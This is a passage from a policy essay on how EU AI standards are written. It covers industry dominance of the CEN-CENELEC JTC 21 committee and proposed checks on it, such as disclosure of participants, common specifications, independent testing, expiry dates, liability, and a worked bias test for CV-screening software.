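In January 2025 the Commission gave two other reasons for not sharing minutes with the public, data protection and copyright. In 2026 it added that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that decide their own procedures, and that the effect of disclosure on their business model "would have to be assessed".

The strength of these objections depends on the document. The standards bodies earn money by selling standards and drafts, and Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access could slow this lucrative business. Free working drafts could plausibly reduce sales in the same way, because a company might use a late draft instead of buying the standard. CEN and CENELEC also hold the rights to exploit what experts contribute, so their interest in the text is legal as well as financial.

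Publishing a list of members would not hurt sales of the standard, so the stronger objection is privacy. CEN and CENELEC could largely meet it by publishing members' employers and countries without their names, although colleagues in a small drafting group would still recognise one another. Minutes are harder to justify publishing than a list, because they could reveal parts of a draft and members may speak less frankly if they expect publication, for instance about how their own company's product failed. A summary of which employers supported or opposed each major change would avoid most of these problems and still provide the record needed to test for capture.

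The Commission already sets conditions on the standards bodies' procedures, which weakens the claim that these are an internal matter. Its AI request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. The Commission could ask for a breakdown of participants by employer in the same report and publish it. The standards bodies could refuse a request with such a condition, but they want the work, and CEN turned down none of the 13 requests it received in 2025. Legislators could also make disclosure compulsory by amending Regulation 1025/2012, which is already up for revision (ECOS, *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation*, 2025).

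### Time, staff and the first draft

A committee with equal numbers of experts from companies and from elsewhere could still produce a text written mostly by companies. Suppose a working group has ten of each. The company experts each have 300 hours a year for it, because it is their job, and the others each have 60. Companies then supply 3,000 of the 3,600 hours, or 83 per cent.

A fairly small amount of money could narrow that gap. At €50 an hour, 300 hours of an expert's time each year would cost €15,000. Paying for one such expert from each of the four funded organisations in each of JTC 21's five working groups would cost €300,000 a year, about 7 per cent of what the EU already gives these organisations. The harder part would probably be finding 20 people who understand both machine learning and standards and don't work for an AI company.

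More hours also help less if they start late. Of the 11 AI documents JTC 21 had published by May 2025, eight were adopted from the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's list, and four more international texts had just passed a vote. None of these is a cited harmonised standard, but a seat in JTC 21 may come too late to change wording already settled in international committees, where the funded organisations have no automatic place.

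BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes letting the Commission specify in a request that a standard must be drafted exclusively at European level. The consumer groups would then at least be present from the start. However, a committee that is already late would have to give up some finished work, and a company could still bring its internal policy to the first meeting when nobody else has brought anything.

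The Code of Practice avoided this problem by having independent chairs write the first draft. JTC 21 could do something similar for the clauses where vendors have most at stake, such as those on testing a CV filter for bias. It could pay a university group to write the first draft and let companies comment on it. The vendors' engineers would still point out tests that don't work, but they would have to argue for a weaker test instead of writing it into the first draft themselves.

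## Safeguards outside the committee

A committee full of vendors would do less harm if someone outside it could reject a weak standard, replace it, or make a company pay for a bad product that met it. EU law allows all of this to some extent. These checks work best when the law sets a specific requirement to compare the standard with, and least well when a standard satisfies every formality but only records what companies already do.

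### Assessment before citation

The European Commission's checklist originally guided outside consultants. The Commission can still hire consultants to advise on a standard when its own staff lack the expertise to judge it, but officials make the decision. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission acknowledged that late rejections and revisions were common when it relied on these consultants, and referred to its 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012.

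Frequent rejections show that reviewers are willing to block standards, but not that the review protects the public. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 100 standards, 27 of them for a missing annex or an outdated cross-reference. The reviewers have then mostly caught clerical faults, and they could still have approved a well-drafted standard that offers little protection.

For AI, the Commission's observers in JTC 21 can point out faults in a standard before it is finished, which saves time. But five of the seven observers belong to one of the two AI Office units whose expertise the final assessment relies on. An official who has spent two years advising a working group may be reluctant to conclude that its standard is inadequate. The Commission could easily reduce that risk by giving the final say on each standard to staff who had not followed its drafting.

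A bigger limitation of the checklist is that none of the criteria the Commission described covers whether a standard requires more than companies already do. For example, a clause requiring vendors to compare men's and women's shortlisting rates by a named method is clear, reproducible and consistent with the Act, so it would probably pass even if every vendor had been doing this for years.

### Formal objections

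After a standard is cited, a national government or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully meet the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If the Commission excluded the bias clause from the citation of a standard for CV filters, vendors could still rely on the other clauses but would have to justify their treatment of bias themselves.

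The dispute over ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, shows how slowly an objection can take effect. The Commission cited a version aligned with the new device law more than 11 years after raising its own objection, and manufacturers kept using the standard throughout.

That objection could rest on a fairly definite phrase in the directive, whereas a government objecting to an AI standard would often have only the word "appropriate" to compare it with. It would also need staff who could find the fault in the standard, and many governments were late even in setting up their AI authorities.

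### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself if two conditions are met. First, it must have asked the standards bodies for a standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must have cited no suitable standard and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

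The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society, academics, CEN and CENELEC. Representatives of national governments vote on the text. A provider that follows the adopted text is presumed to conform, while one that uses its own solution must show that it is at least equivalent.

By February 2026 CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines, so the Commission's power to act depended mainly on what counted as a reasonable period. The Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plan to use common specifications. It valued standards as a record of the state of the art and of agreement between industry and society, and thought guidance could fill the gaps until the standards were ready. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that fell short.

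The reply made the threat of common specifications less useful. In the five-firm example, a company accepts a stricter standard when it expects something worse if the committee fails. Guidance creates no presumption of conformity, but it doesn't impose a stricter test either, so a vendor has little to fear from it.

The Commission has written demanding specifications before. In 2022 it adopted a set for high-risk diagnostic tests, including those that screen donated blood for HIV. The maker of such a test must try it on at least 5,000 blood donors and get the right result for at least 99.5 per cent of the uninfected ones, which allows about 25 false alarms. It must also test hundreds of samples from infected people. Officials had decades of hospital experience to draw on and an agreed definition of a false result, but they have no comparable experience with CV filters and no agreed definition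 of bias.

In a separate package, Omnibus IV, the Commission has proposed common specifications for many other product laws. Industry associations opposed this in their *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications*, calling themselves "the main stakeholder contributing to the development of European standards" and warning of a "parallel structure". They have an interest in keeping the work in committees where they hold most of the seats. But KAN, which represents occupational safety in German standardisation, has also taken a critical view, as its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* notes.

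*Common Specifications*, from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, recommends clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy when officials draft such specifications. Officials still have to learn from companies what is feasible, and a company can tell them in a private meeting where no consumer group can reply. The workshops for the Code of Practice drew the same complaint.

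### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The Commission hopes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Even a four-year process, counted from the first request in May 2023, would have produced the AI standards in May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's high-risk obligations were originally due to start.

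The proposal sets clearer deadlines for requested standards and treats common specifications as "a targeted fallback measure". These provisions could put more pressure on a committee if the Commission is prepared to use the fallback. The proposal also strengthens the duty of European and national bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It creates repositories where people can read, for free, standards developed under EU law.

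*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, describes a provision that would require standards bodies to publish a list of all the interested parties who take part in developing each standard. This would largely answer the complaint about JTC 21's secrecy. But if the list can include a consultancy without the client who pays for the consultant's time, the least visible form of company influence will stay hidden.

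Other parts of the proposal could give industry new ways to write rules. The Commission could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and it could ask other standards organisations to help with urgent or highly specialised work. Safety tests for the most advanced AI models would fit that description. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could then try to have its own text accepted, though the proposal attaches conditions and safeguards to using outside specifications.

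An outside organisation may also be more open than CEN. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, lets anyone read its drafts, while JTC 21 does not. OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in computing, welcomed the reform. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) expects it to benefit open-source communities significantly. The important question is whether the Commission will require outside bodies to publish drafts, disclose participants' employers and answer objections before it gives their work legal effect.

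The proposal would also let companies use interim documents to support conformity before a full standard exists. The president of the small-business association SMEunited pointed out in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that this could give small firms legal certainty sooner. But CEN can publish one type of interim document, the "technical specification", without a public enquiry. If a technical specification created a presumption of conformity, companies could rely on it before most outsiders had seen a draft, and would then have less reason to finish the full standard.

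Small-business groups also worry that the proposal seems to limit the EU-funded organisations to work on standards the Commission has requested, although much of the wording in JTC 21's texts comes from international committees. Their other worry is that paying for free access to standards could reduce the budget for sending small firms' experts to meetings. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) renewed the call for stronger representation of small firms.

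CEN and CENELEC support faster work but think parts of the proposal would weaken the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). They are already changing their own procedure. CEN and CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* explains that, from early 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry will normally go straight to publication. A formal vote will be needed only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. This is better than the fast track for AI standards, which leaves comments for the next version, but it still gives a hurried committee a reason to put off a good technical suggestion, because accepting it would require another vote.

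Parliament and national governments have not yet examined the proposal and could change any part of it. Most of the proposal concerns who takes part, how fast they work and who can read the result. A more open committee could still agree on a standard that requires nothing new of companies, so the content of the standards needs separate checks.

### Requiring a result

A standard can specify what a product must achieve and leave the method to the company. The HIV specification lets a manufacturer use any chemistry, but a test fails if it misses infected samples or gives too many false positives, even if every rival's test does the same. Incumbents' current practice then matters much less, because the limit is based on what patients need.

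Companies still have to pay for the trial, and one large enough to detect rare errors is expensive. They may also design products that do well in the test but not in ordinary use, as carmakers did with the old emissions cycle. For many AI systems, nobody yet knows what threshold to require. A badly chosen threshold can be worse than none if companies neglect everything it doesn't cover.

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets limits without officials having to know in advance what is achievable. They look for the most energy-efficient product on the market and base a target on it. Each manufacturer has several years to reach that target, on average across its sales. The energy efficiency of air conditioners rose by about 68 per cent between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than officials had expected, though some of that improvement would have happened without the programme.

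Top Runner starts from the strongest company's current practice, whereas a consensus committee tends towards what the weakest firm will accept. A leading company might hold back its best model to keep the target low, but it would lose sales. The approach works for energy use, which is easy to measure and which customers pay for. The fairness of a CV filter is harder to measure, and buyers don't suffer when the filter is unfair.

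### Making standards expire

CEN and ISO review their standards, usually every five years, but the committee that wrote a standard also reviews it. If the committee does nothing, the text stands. ISO 14971 had passed such a review just before the Commission objected to it.

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed, so the people who benefit from it have to defend it. EU law, for example, bans certain hazardous substances in electronics but grants exemptions where no good substitute exists. Most exemptions last at most five years, and a company that wants a renewal has to apply 18 months in advance and justify it.

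In practice, exemptions have outlasted the deadline, because they stay valid while the Commission considers a renewal application. Exemptions for mercury in fluorescent lamps were due to end in July 2016. Manufacturers applied for renewal, the Commission took until the end of 2021 to decide, and common types of lamp stayed legal until 2023. An expiry date for AI standards would need a rule for what happens if officials have not decided on renewal by then.

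An event, rather than a fixed date, can also trigger a review. The American insurers designed a new crash test after virtually every car had earned a good rating in the old one. A standards committee could adopt a similar rule requiring it to reconsider a limit once most products beat it easily. Companies would object, with some reason, that they can't plan a product around a limit that may change halfway through the product's development. A notice period of a year or two would address much of that objection but keep the old limit in force longer.

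### Learning from incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The authorities inform the Commission, but the article does not require anyone to pass the lessons on to JTC 21 or oblige the committee to respond.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which writes the rules through its aviation agency. The department may refuse a recommendation, but it must reply in writing within 90 days and give its reasons. A similar rule for AI standards would cost little beyond the investigators' salaries. The committee could still disagree with a recommendation, but it would find it hard to ignore a known fault.

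Incident reports will reveal much more about AI that controls machinery than about recruitment software, because a plane crash is impossible to miss but a biased shortlist looks like any other. Medical registries avoided a similar problem by recording every patient, including those whose implants seemed fine. The equivalent for recruitment software would be regular statistics on everyone who applied.

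Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate selection rates by sex and ethnicity every year, and to publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Reporting rules that leave this judgment to companies will produce little data.

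### Tests that vendors do not write

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face-recognition software for more than two decades. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, but some showed far smaller differences. NIST set no pass mark, but its results showed that large differences were avoidable. A committee of the weaker vendors would have had little reason to point this out.

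NIST's face-recognition testing is also the best answer to the objection that governments lack the expertise to test AI. NIST needed statisticians, computers and a large collection of photographs from other government agencies. It didn't need to know how to build a leading face-recognition system, or even how the submitted programs worked. EU law relies on similar expertise when it requires designated reference laboratories to verify a manufacturer's claims about an HIV test before the test goes on sale.

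The objection is stronger for the most advanced AI models. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires access from the company and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, at much higher pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit such people and publish respected research, but it depends largely on companies' cooperation to test models before release. The Illinois audits will face a related problem if the auditors have only the developer's own framework to test against.

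Governments can buy some of the expertise they lack. The European Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for AI standards, and such grants can pay for subcontracted experts. Similar grants could pay a university or public laboratory to design a test. Officials would have to keep the test data secret and replace it regularly, since a vendor that submitted a hundred versions of its product could learn the right answers by trial and error. An independent laboratory can also design a bad test, so companies should still be able to criticise the method in public.

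### Liability for a product that met the standard

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owner of two tugs liable after the coal barges they were towing sank in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. The crews had missed the weather warnings because neither tug had a working radio. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

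If courts follow this principle, a company can't rely on a standard that it knows is too weak. It has to ask whether a better method exists, whatever its competitors do, and its insurer will probably ask too. The threat of liability works without any official predicting the danger.

The EU's new product liability directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can escape liability if a mandatory legal rule caused the defect, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one should not be enough. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. In 1997 the Court of Justice ruled that the same defence in the previous directive referred to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. That test is much stricter than standards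 bodies' definition of "state of the art".

However, the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the loss of a job opportunity. A rejected applicant would have to bring a discrimination claim, usually against the employer. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that such an applicant has no right to find out whom the employer hired, although a complete refusal to provide information can count as evidence of discrimination. Applicants who don't know how the software ranked others will seldom have enough evidence to sue.

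American job applicants have sued a software vendor directly. Derek Mobley, who said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs, accused Workday of discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. Both rulings were procedural and did not decide whether the software discriminated.

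Vendors can fairly complain that the law is unpredictable if they can be held liable after complying with a standard. A forty-person company might follow every clause of an official standard and still be bankrupted by a lawsuit in which a judge with no statistical training chose between two experts. As a compromise, courts could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care unless the company knew or should have known of a danger that the standard overlooked. This rule would not have protected the cigarette companies, because their own files showed they knew that smokers covered the filter ventilation holes that testing machines left open.

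### One requirement written in two ways

A bias clause based on current practice might read: "The provider shall compare shortlisting rates for men and women by a recognised method and shall document the result." This clause sets no limit on the difference between the two rates. Many vendors could meet it immediately, including one whose filter shortlists men at a rate 6 percentage points higher than women.

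The clause could specify a result. Suppose a public institute holds 10,000 secret pairs of CVs. The two CVs in each pair differ only in the name and other signs of the applicant's sex. The institute runs the filter on every pair and counts how many times the filter shortlists only one of the two CVs.

| | Current practice | Measurable result |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The provider chooses | 10,000 secret pairs, partly replaced every year |
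| Who runs the test | The provider | The public institute |
| Pass mark | None | Neither sex has an advantage of 1 percentage point or more, with 95 per cent confidence |
| When the committee must reconsider | At its regular review | When three-quarters of the filters tested in a year have an advantage below 0.5 points, or when an authority finds serious bias in a filter that passed |
| If the committee does nothing | The clause stays | The presumption of conformity for this clause lapses after 12 months |

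Suppose the filter shortlists only the man in 200 pairs and only the woman in 150. Men then have an advantage of 0.5 percentage points, and the institute can be 95 per cent confident that the true figure is below about 0.8, so the filter passes. If the institute had tested only 200 pairs in total and found the same proportions, it could have shown only that the figure was below about 2.7, and the filter would fail. A small test therefore no longer helps the vendor, because the vendor now has to show that the bias is small, instead of somebody else having to show that it is large.

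The matched pairs would not reveal a bias against career breaks, because both CVs in a pair contain the same breaks. The clause would need a second limit, for example on how far a break can lower the ranking of an equally qualified applicant. Someone would have to decide which applicants are equally qualified, and recruiters might reasonably disagree.

If preparing and checking each pair took 15 minutes at €50 an hour, the set would cost €125,000. Separate sets for the EU's 24 official languages would cost €3 million, without allowing for different occupations. Vendors could share that cost through test fees, but unless small vendors paid a low fee, the clause would mostly protect their larger rivals.

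The committee should not choose the limit of 1 point alone. Several JTC 21 experts doubted that they had the right to decide how much bias applicants must accept, and BEUC wants EU law to bar standards from defining fundamental rights at all. The Commission could set the limit in its request for the standard, after a public debate, and leave the committee to specify how to measure bias. The Commission could also include an expiry date in its decision to cite the standard. Such decisions can already restrict a citation, but it is less clear that Regulation 1025/2012 would allow an expiry date before a replacement exists.
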